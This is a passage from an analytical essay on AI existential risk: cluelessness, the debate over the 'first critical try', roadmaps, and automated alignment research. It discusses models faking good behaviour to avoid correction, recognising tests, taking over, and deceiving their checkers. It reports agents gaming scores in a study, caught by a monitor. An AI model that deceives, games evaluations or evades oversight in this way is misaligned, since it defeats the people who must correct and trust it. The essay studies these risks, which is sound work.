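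Prohibitions can mostly be stated in advance, because people can describe a discovery by its effects before they know how it works. Szilárd could say what he feared, and who should keep quiet about it, years before anyone had found a nuclear chain reaction that worked. Likewise, people can write the rule "Nobody may build a system that humans can't shut down" without knowing how to build such a system.

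New knowledge can still weaken a prohibition. A limit on the computing power companies may use for training would protect people less if researchers found a way to train the same system with a tenth as much. The Montreal negotiators had a similar problem and scheduled reviews to deal with it. Popper's argument is a good reason to plan for revising a ban rather than to go without one.

Procedures also avoid this problem, but only in part. NIST opened its contest for new encryption without knowing which mathematics would hold up, and its officials couldn't have known whether the contest would produce anything safe by a particular date. The same applies to automated alignment research, in which developers use AI systems to do research meant to make later systems safe. A developer can describe the procedure now. But anyone who promises that it will succeed before superintelligence arrives, or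 is certain that it will fail, is predicting the growth of knowledge.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that things will be fine because "we have literally no idea what will happen." Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, so he expected humanity to survive, but he thought Cowen's reasoning would be bad even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. He then tried three ways to turn it into a better argument.

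Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence people should stick to that low base rate. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. It would be odd to feel reassured because no starship had ever killed anyone before. The base rate also depends on which comparison you choose. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everybody, which suggests a figure near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the new species wiped out the old one each time, which suggests 100%. His palaeontology is doubtful, but his point is only that the choice of comparison needs an argument, which Cowen hasn't given.

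Extinction doesn't have a chance of about 1% just because it is one possibility among a hundred. Counting scenarios gives a probability only if all of them are equally detailed and equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. The aliens on the starship might want to study humans, buy uranium, win converts to their religion or settle on Venus, but adding more items to this list doesn't make the ship any safer.

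The last version is that people should assume anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, before anyone had studied the question. He thinks people in such cases have to make a best guess and defend it. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 1%, or the 5% to 10% that seemed typical among AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey, so he doesn't have to defend any particular number.

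Alexander's argument works well against the idea that ignorance is reassuring. It doesn't address Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible, because Alexander quotes Cowen's post at length but leaves that passage out. Someone could agree that AI might well kill everybody and still believe, as Cowen does, that holding back would be worse.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is also shaky. He says that someone who knows nothing at all about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" By this rule, a person who knows nothing about AI should give a 50% chance that it will kill everyone. But if the same person considers three outcomes (everyone dies, people live under the rule of machines, or people stay in charge) and again treats them evenly, the chance of extinction drops to a third, even though the person has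 learned nothing new. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities, which is what Alexander had just criticized in Cowen. Some philosophers conclude that a person in deep ignorance shouldn't settle on a single number at all, which matters a great deal when the person has to decide what to do.

### Cluelessness about the effects of an action

The LessWrong commenter Shmi doubted that anyone could tell whether an action would raise or lower the risk. Philosophers call this kind of problem *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Arrhenius's mistaken belief that global warming would do good is a mild historical example.

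In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of uncertainty about an act's long-term effects from a troubling one. Even trivial acts have huge effects that nobody can foresee. If someone holds a door open, a stranger gets home a few seconds later, which may change which children are born, and one of them may become a tyrant. But letting the door swing shut could just as easily lead to a tyrant. Greaves argues that in simple cases like this, people can reasonably treat the unforeseeable effects as balanced and ignore them.

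In complex cases, people have reasons to expect particular effects, but the reasons conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. Bednets, for example, save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of the population, which may affect economic growth, the pace of technology, the number of farmed animals and the risk of human extinction. Nobody can assume that these effects cancel out, because there is a separate argument about each.

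In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applied the problem to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He argued that many of the movement's rankings of good causes lose their support if people take indirect effects seriously and accept a permissive rule for choosing under deep uncertainty. One such ranking puts the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, above the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children.

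Readers argued about this under *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (Pablo, 2019), a forum post that announced the paper. Halstead objected that similar reasoning ought to leave people clueless about their own interests, yet Halstead still did not intend to walk blindly into the road. Max Daniel replied that people's own lives are much easier to manage. For example, someone can quit a job that turns out badly, but can't reverse the result of saving a drowning child who grows up to be a dictator.

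Daniel also thought, and still did in 2023, that some ways of avoiding human extinction escape the problem. But he meant only that such actions exist. A particular attempt to prevent extinction might achieve nothing or even increase the risk. Most of the difficulty of choosing what to do about AI therefore remains, because people can agree that extinction would be terrible without knowing which actions would prevent it.

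Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument furthest in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He thinks that people who want to do good impartially, counting everyone everywhere for all time, face what he calls *unawareness*, which is worse than ordinary uncertainty. They can describe some outcomes only coarsely and have never thought of others. For example, "misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the territory.

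DiGiovanni argues that people can't assume the effects nobody has thought of will cancel out, as they do in Greaves's simple cases, because people keep discovering new considerations, and each discovery should change what they expect from those still undiscovered. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might learn of the argument that public sympathy for AI systems would help misaligned ones take over. They should presumably become more pessimistic about whatever else they have missed, but it is unclear by how much. The considerations that occur to people are also a biased sample, because an urge to act brings to mind reasons for acting, some kinds of risk aversion bring to mind reasons against it, and people hear mostly from their own circle.

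### What a range of probabilities can settle

DiGiovanni represents this state of mind with *imprecise credences*. A person holds a set of complete probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence, instead of a single probability for each outcome. In his example, one assignment gives 80% to the paperclip version of the takeover and 20% to the version that leaves humans something, and another swaps the two figures.

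Suppose that the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10. The expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is 2 under one assignment and 8 under the other. On DiGiovanni's view, the person's evidence doesn't determine a single number, so they aren't trying to find out which of these is correct.

A person with several expected values for each option needs a rule for comparing options. Mogensen discusses one called *maximality*, and DiGiovanni adopts a version of it. If P is the set of admissible probability assignments and EV is expected value, then

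A is better than B if and only if EV(A) > EV(B) under every assignment in P.

If the assignments disagree, the options are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. A small improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one, but incomparable options can stay incomparable after one improves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people disagree about some action on AI. On the most pessimistic assignment, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and on the most optimistic, it lowers the chance by 3. The table shows how many points each option takes off the risk, so a minus sign means the risk goes up. The last column adds a safeguard that lowers the risk by another half-point on every assignment.

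| Probability assignment | Do nothing | Act | Act with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pessimistic | 0 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Middling | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Most optimistic | 0 | +3 | +3.5 |

Acting is worse than doing nothing in the first row and better in the other two, so the rule doesn't settle whether to act. Someone who used the midpoint of the range instead would calculate (−2 + 3) / 2 = 0.5 and act, for an expected reduction of half a percentage point in the risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that would save about 40 million lives in expectation, so it matters a lot which method is right.

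Even with the safeguard, the rule doesn't settle whether to act. But acting with the safeguard beats acting without it in every row, so a strict follower of the rule can recommend the safeguard to anyone who is going to act anyway. People who are clueless about whether to do something can still know that one way of doing it is better than another. Real safeguards have side effects of their own, so the comparison is rarely this clean.

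Both methods are fragile. If a critic shows that the action could raise the risk by 4 points rather than 2, the midpoint goes from +0.5 to −0.5 and the advice reverses. DiGiovanni objects more generally that reducing the set to one number restores a precision that people had no grounds for. Maximality, by contrast, would give no verdict even if the worst case were only a hundredth of a point of extra risk and the action could do a great deal of good. A single assignment at the edge of the set can block a verdict, and nobody knows exactly where the edge is. Some planners avoid both methods by looking for robust actions, which do acceptably well across many futures.

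DiGiovanni applies the rule to AI control, which is research into using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He estimates that this work could do anything from lowering the chance of a lasting AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. The work might make AI companies complacent, accelerate capabilities, or draw in people who would have reduced the risk more elsewhere. DiGiovanni says he made up the figures to illustrate his point that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

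The result still depends on whether the evidence allows for a range that extends to harm. Greaves first described complex cluelessness, but she and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, don't think that imprecision undermines the case for working on AI risk. They doubt that any reasonable set of assignments includes one on which such work saves as little as a thousandth of a life per $100. DiGiovanni replies that this greatly understates how often such work could backfire.

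Some of DiGiovanni's doubts are also irrelevant to people who only want to avert an AI catastrophe. He distinguishes *outcome robustness*, which means that preventing an outcome would make things better overall, from *implementation robustness*, which means that an action would prevent the outcome without doing as much damage elsewhere. For example, he isn't sure that humans spreading through space would be better than misaligned AI doing so, given exotic possibilities such as alien civilisations. Someone who just doesn't want everyone alive today to die can ignore that doubt, but not the doubts about implementation, which affect even the most popular technical remedy.

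### Does alignment research make the danger worse?

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds the world towards catastrophe. He takes seriously the possibility of AI escaping human control, but he thinks the underlying danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever, or whatever, uses it. Science may contain what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could kill most of humanity, and superintelligence could find them quickly.

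Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist who asks an AI system for help with a deadly virus. An aligned system would refuse, but other people could build systems that wouldn't, or remove the safeguards from existing ones. He cites a study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars further training an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents.

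Nielsen argues that alignment research does harm by making AI more attractive. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Chatbots were often offensive before RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped to start an enormously well-funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects companies to keep paying for alignment because it makes their products acceptable, while nobody has a comparable commercial reason to pay for better governance or for defences against recipes for ruin.

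Nielsen wants the world to have alignment, but he thinks companies will supply it anyway, so one more person would do more good working on governance, a slowdown, new institutions or defensive technology. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society. He writes that he has never hoped so desperately to be totally wrong. He also admits that his alternative has a version of the same problem, because people who work on governance and defences will increasingly have to use AI, which also strengthens the companies.

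Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment work has probably brought such a system closer, while also making it less likely that a single system will dominate. He called the issue very complicated.

Nielsen's argument depends on three claims: alignment research makes AI more attractive, this speeds up development, and people lose time they would have used to prepare. The history of RLHF is good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to judge, because nobody knows how long it would have taken to make a popular chatbot without RLHF, or whether another technique would have worked instead. The third is false if governments would have wasted the extra years.

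Suppose, using invented numbers, a programme of alignment research lowers the chance of losing control by 1 to 3 percentage points but adds 0 to 3 points of other risk by speeding up development. The net benefit then ranges from 1 − 3 = −2 points in the worst case to 3 − 0 = +3 points in the best, the same range as in the table.

Splitting the range this way shows what evidence would settle the matter. If researchers could establish that faster development adds at most 0.9 points of risk, the worst case would become a net gain of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, and even maximality would favour the programme, although its benefit would be as uncertain as before. Researchers could start by measuring how much past safety techniques increased sales and investment, but they would still have to judge what people would have done with the extra time.

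### Acting on a tentative judgement

The philosopher Richard Chappell's reply to DiGiovanni, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), defends fallibilism, the view that people can act on a judgement while accepting that it may be wrong. Chappell grants that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best, but someone who faces a hard question can still hope that further study will help. Cluelessness in DiGiovanni's sense means that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. Chappell considers that much too strong a claim to accept in advance. He adds that it would mean nobody could say that starting a nuclear war would be bad overall, and he is more confident that this is false than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true.

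Chappell thinks DiGiovanni confuses two questions when he calls any precise probability arbitrary. The evidence may support one figure better than the others even if people may have no procedure for finding it. Chappell also argues that effects nobody knows anything about can't outweigh the reasons people do have. Saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and people's ignorance about the distant future doesn't change that. He concedes that the answer is less simple when people can see considerations on both sides, and in those cases he relies on judgement.

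He adds a general principle that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to turn out well in the long run. This principle supports bednets more strongly than alignment research. Nielsen agrees that alignment research looks good in the short run, but he argues that its benefits lead to the later damage. A general tendency is weak evidence against a specific mechanism like that.

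A commenter replied to Chappell by inventing an "Anti-Richard", whose best guess is that starting a nuclear war would be good overall. Anti-Richard thinks the survivors might be more peaceful and resilient, or humanity might die out and leave the universe to aliens with better values. He knows all the same arguments as Chappell but weighs them differently, so the commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement more than Anti-Richard's, or more than a coin flip.

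Chappell answered that no neutral procedure could settle this, and that the same challenge applies to every belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. In the end, people have to judge which claims are more credible. The commenter replied that people can trust their judgement that jumping off a cliff would kill them, because evolution has removed those who thought otherwise, but that nothing has ever corrected anyone's judgement about the effects of a nuclear war until the end of time.

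DiGiovanni (2026) uses a similar standard in *Cluelessness*, a summary of his case, trusting intuitive comparisons when people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Some critics say that no two options can be incomparable because people always have to choose. He replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer either option. Others say that people's hunches about what does good are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni finds no direct evidence of that for effects on this scale, and says nobody knows how to weigh the successes of short-term forecasters against the biases in which considerations people think of.

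By this standard, people are better placed to judge some parts of an AI proposal than others. They have long experience of inspectors, licences and export controls, and know something about when each fails, but they have no experience of living alongside superintelligence. A confident prediction that a treaty's inspectors would find most large data centres therefore deserves more trust than a confident prediction that the treaty would save the world. Chappell's fallibilism justifies acting on the first prediction, provided that whoever acts keeps checking it, but gives less support to staking everything on the second.

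DiGiovanni's argument is only about reasons that come from the good of everyone for all time, and he accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people. Someone who works on AI because they don't want their family and neighbours to die can set most of that argument aside, although they still have to answer Nielsen. DiGiovanni also asks people who work on AI risk only because nobody has offered them anything better to admit it, because they will then find it easier to change course if somebody does.

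## Must the technical answer be known before the dangerous system is built?

Physicists had time to recover from Joliot's paper in 1939, and governments had time to tighten the ozone treaty once they saw it was too weak. Some people who worry about AI think developers won't be able to recover from a mistake with superintelligence, and will therefore need a working alignment method before they build it. Others think developers can learn most of what they need from the weaker systems they build first.

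### One critical try

The best-known statement of the first view is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says most of the danger comes from one of them, the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try". This is the first time people run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that a bad enough mistake with a strong one would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

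Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months.

Yudkowsky illustrates what the textbook might contain with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a function called a sigmoid, which is complicated and works badly in networks with many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, x). ReLU is much simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it and establish that it worked. Yudkowsky expects today's alignment methods to resemble sigmoids. His view is close to Popper's point that nobody can state a future discovery in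 advance, but he adds that this discovery must come before the dangerous system is built.

The deadline exists because other developers catch up. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. So a careful company can't just build something weak and safe. In his view, somebody has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and only wants to show how capable the system would have to be. This makes the problem much harder, because a system that capable could also kill everyone. The argument depends on his judgement that governments won't halt progress in both chips and software everywhere, since such a halt would make the act unnecessary.

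### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers usually train a model by letting it act, grading the result and adjusting the model. They can't do this with actions that would kill the graders, so they have to train in safe conditions and hope the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to doubt that it will.

Some problems may appear only in capable systems. A model has no reason to fake good behaviour until it understands that people are training it and would change it if they saw its real aims. Only a system that could defeat its makers has to decide whether to do so. Researchers can simulate that choice for a weak model and train it to choose well, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce shallow fixes that fail in a superintelligence.

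Researchers could also try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory. For that to be enough, he says, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each in the right form, and find fixes that still work in the stronger system. He also expects AI abilities to increase suddenly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on people's genes, and for a very long time human desires served that end fairly well. They served it less well once people were clever enough to give themselves new options. For example, people invented contraception and had fewer children, though they still desired sex.

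### Does alignment require prediction?

*AGI Ruin* argues that reading an AI's plans before it carries them out can't make up for these doubts. If a system is useful because it knows things people don't, people won't be able to work out all the consequences of what it proposes. Yudkowsky compares this to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the thirteenth century. People could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

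In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment. When someone calls a system safe, they mean that its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as ones in which humanity survives. So anyone who claims to have aligned an AI is predicting what it will do.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, suggests an objection. Its makers couldn't predict its next move, but they knew its goal, so they could predict that the move would help it win. Perhaps people could similarly trust a superintelligence if they knew its goal.

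Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this only shifts the problem to finding out what the system's goal is. If the goal is just a summary of how the system tends to behave, nobody can know it without first predicting that behaviour. If the system picked up its goal in training, researchers have to discover which goal it picked up. For example, a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors. If it prefers red floors, it might start painting the ground when it is outside the maze and has red paint. Engineers could be sure of a goal they had written into the system directly, but nobody knows how to build a general AI that way.

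They also suspect that the necessary predictions are impossible. They start from the premise that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates. If people had a simple method for predicting whether an AI would decide to do something harmful, a clever enough AI could use it to learn its own decision in advance. That would contradict the premise, so no such method can exist.

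This proves less than it seems to, because it concerns certainty, which engineers don't offer about bridges either. It also treats broad predictions as if they were as hard as detailed ones. A host who hasn't decided what to cook can still be confident that the meal won't poison the guests. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related criticism of an earlier result by Alfonseca and colleagues, who showed that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. By the same reasoning, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it works as a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. Developers only have to show that the particular system they built is safe.

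If prediction were impossible, people with detailed plans would do no better than people who improvise, and the argument would be a reason not to build the system at all. The weaker claim that alignment involves prediction is hard to deny, because a developer with a promising training method still needs some reason to expect it to work where nobody has tested it.

### Do surviving worlds have a plan?

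*AGI Ruin* ends by complaining that humanity has no plan. Yudkowsky says that in a world that was going to survive, people would have written one decades earlier and made it public. The people in charge would look for flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to critics.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, examines several developers' ideas. Elon Musk wanted his company xAI to make a "truth-seeking" AI. After the company told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. They add that an AI that did value truth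 above all else would still be lethal, because happy, free humans aren't an efficient way of producing truths. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has proposed making AI submissive to people, but they found his proposal hard to criticise because it had so few specifics.

The supplement also warns readers not to assume that companies have better plans in private. Companies can employ experts and ignore them on questions that don't affect profits. Banks, for example, still required passwords made of short strings of symbols in 2025, although a long, memorable phrase is stronger and the man who wrote the official US advice in favour of such strings apologised for it in 2017. This is a good reason not to assume that anyone has a secret plan, but it doesn't show that the published ideas are bad.

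Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agrees that powerful AI could well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But in the 26th of his 27 disagreements, he doubts that "surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Eliezer is looking for" and adds that Yudkowsky seems to misunderstand what successful plans are like.

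Christiano rejects the idea that survivors need a complete plan, but he still wishes people had a better roadmap. Elsewhere in the same post, he says that no current approach is likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that if the problem is severe and arrives quickly, people would be much better off with a clearer plan further in advance. They would still have to adapt, but they would start with something that looked as if it could work on paper.

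### What can people learn before the critical try?

Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky is the most important. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn about alignment from experiments before then. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims. In Christiano's view, researchers can study small-scale alignment failures and work on theoretical questions, as in other sciences. He worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it first. He concludes that having one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

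*AGI Ruin* says that weaker systems provide information, so the disagreement is about how useful that information is. Christiano thinks it is very useful, for several reasons. Developers keep training as intelligence gradually increases, rather than leaping from a weak system to a strong one, and researchers can study deception well before it becomes lethal. Yudkowsky had guessed that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after deception does, when appearances are no longer trustworthy. Christiano replies that this hardly changes the odds, because researchers lose anyway if they fail to solve deception, and can go on to study the remaining problems if they succeed.

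He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. If people had carefully bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks the results would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the process might still break down at abilities far beyond human. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought people could check its contributions, because in nearly every field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one.

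Events since 2022 have supported Christiano on some of this. Researchers study deception in models that can't take over, and AI agents now do useful alignment research. But *AGI Ruin* is mainly about what happens once a system could take over, and no experiment has tested that.

### How large is the leap?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended a view like Christiano's in an exchange on LessWrong in 2026. Speaking for himself, not the company, he said that his plan, if it counted as one, was to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He expected to run into problems he hadn't foreseen.

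Shah also anticipated the reply that people get only one try. He said the sensible point behind it is that a safety method must at some stage transfer from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. He argued that this gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model released in late 2025, and superintelligence.

Suppose that superintelligence is twenty generations of models away, and that the twelfth generation is the first that could take over. A method fixed today would have to work for all twenty. On Shah's approach, developers revise their methods with each generation, so the only untested step is from the eleventh to the twelfth. If the twelfth turns out well, it can help with the thirteenth.

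This reasoning holds only if the steps between generations stay small. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation may improve on the last by more than before, and developers may have less time to study it. Even a small gain in ability can give a system much more opportunity to do harm. A clerk's spotless record is weak evidence of what the clerk would do with the key to the safe if the clerk has never had it.

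Much therefore depends on why weak models behave well. A model that has the goals its developers intended should behave much the same once it is able to take over, but a model that behaves well only to avoid getting caught would stop at that point. Researchers can test a model by making it believe it has a chance to escape, but a capable model may recognise the test. They need a way to tell the two kinds of model apart, and they can state that problem now even though they don't have a reliable solution.

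### What Apollo and the Manhattan Project had at the start

Shah's critic expected large, important projects to have a roadmap, which they described as a list of the core technical problems with plausible solutions to try, even if the project later dropped them all. They offered ten-to-one odds that programmes such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had one quite early. Shah said that in his experience such planning suits projects of up to about ten person-years, but not large and novel ones. He added that it isn't the standard advice for start-ups either.

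The history of the atomic bomb supports parts of both positions. In May 1942, the committee in charge of American bomb research knew of five possible ways to make the explosive material. Three separated the useful kind of uranium from the rest, and two used reactors to make plutonium. The committee couldn't tell which would work, so it recommended pursuing all five. When scientists gathered at Los Alamos the next year, they planned to set off the bomb by firing one piece of material into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that this wouldn't work with plutonium from their reactors, so they reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which had been a sideline until then.

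Apollo also began with several possible methods. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a moon landing within the decade, NASA hadn't decided how to get there. It considered flying straight to the surface, joining spacecraft in Earth orbit, and sending a small lander down from lunar orbit. It chose the lander in 1962.

So the critic would probably win the bet. But the programmes had a set of candidate solutions, and they needed years of trial and error to learn which to keep. They could also survive their failures. A fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a test in 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule.

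The Manhattan Project faced one question that nobody could settle by trial. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it wouldn't. They could trust the answer because they already understood the relevant physics quite well. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating what goals a trained model will have.

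Shah replied that by the critic's definition Google DeepMind does have a roadmap, in a long 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper deals with AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right goals, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. They then use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. The approach assumes that abilities won't jump sharply without a comparable jump in the computing power and effort that go into the models.

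The paper names problems and candidate methods but leaves many research questions open. It sets no dates and doesn't commit the company to stopping if the methods fail. Shah thinks the lines of defence could extend to superintelligence, while his critic wanted DeepMind to say openly that it has no plan for a misaligned superintelligence. They were using "plan" differently. DeepMind has a roadmap for AI at about the level of top human experts, but nothing close to a complete plan for AI beyond that level. It would help the public if companies said this explicitly.

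### AI agents as alignment researchers

Some developers hope that automated alignment research will answer the questions the roadmaps leave open, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to pursue this idea. The team has since collapsed, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy.

AI agents have done well in early tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that they outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described a broader test that set agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattering users, seeking power, and giving in to tricks that get round a model's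 safeguards.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

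share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model went from 40% to 70% on an honesty test, for example, the method would have closed half the gap, (70 − 40) / (100 − 40). Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't succeed by doing well on only one test.

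Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

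The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The AI figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is perhaps more telling. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

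In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues tried something closer to what developers would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model did improve the stronger one, but the two were close in ability and the early version had already received some of Anthropic's alignment training, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen with a much larger gap.

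### Failures that nobody has specified

All of these results depended on people having already named the failure and built good tests for it. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A real fix required somebody to understand the failure well enough to measure it in several ways.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents have nothing to improve against. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on something for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment might then fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get. *AGI Ruin* expects these problems to matter most, so the study is encouraging about known failures but isn't evidence that unknown ones will be manageable.

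Tests can also miss damage even when they measure it. The chosen methods lowered the small models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability, because with only 200 questions each drop was within the margin of error. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

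For failures without a benchmark, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make that judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, the model being tested has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

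The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they do very well on general tests. Even 60% is weak evidence of judgement. Someone flipping a coin would match at least 55 of the 92 answers about one time in 25, and with many models tested, it is more likely that at least one would score that high by luck. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the test gives little evidence about which model judges best.

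These scores may understate what models can do. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little room to think and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The scores measure agreement with experts rather than correctness, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have reduced the danger more.

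The human researchers' results are at least as worrying. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and before Baig and colleagues removed the less confident answers. Christiano's rule that checking is easier than inventing works well for the ten measurable failures, where a test gives the answer, but much less well for deciding what to research, because experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better.

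### Can people check AI's research?

This difficulty is one of the main objections to automated alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell correct solutions to the alignment problem from incorrect ones, and that an AI able to solve it would also be clever enough to deceive them. If a company spots a flaw in the AI's proposal, it can keep asking for new ones until they are so complicated that nobody can find anything wrong, even though flaws may remain.

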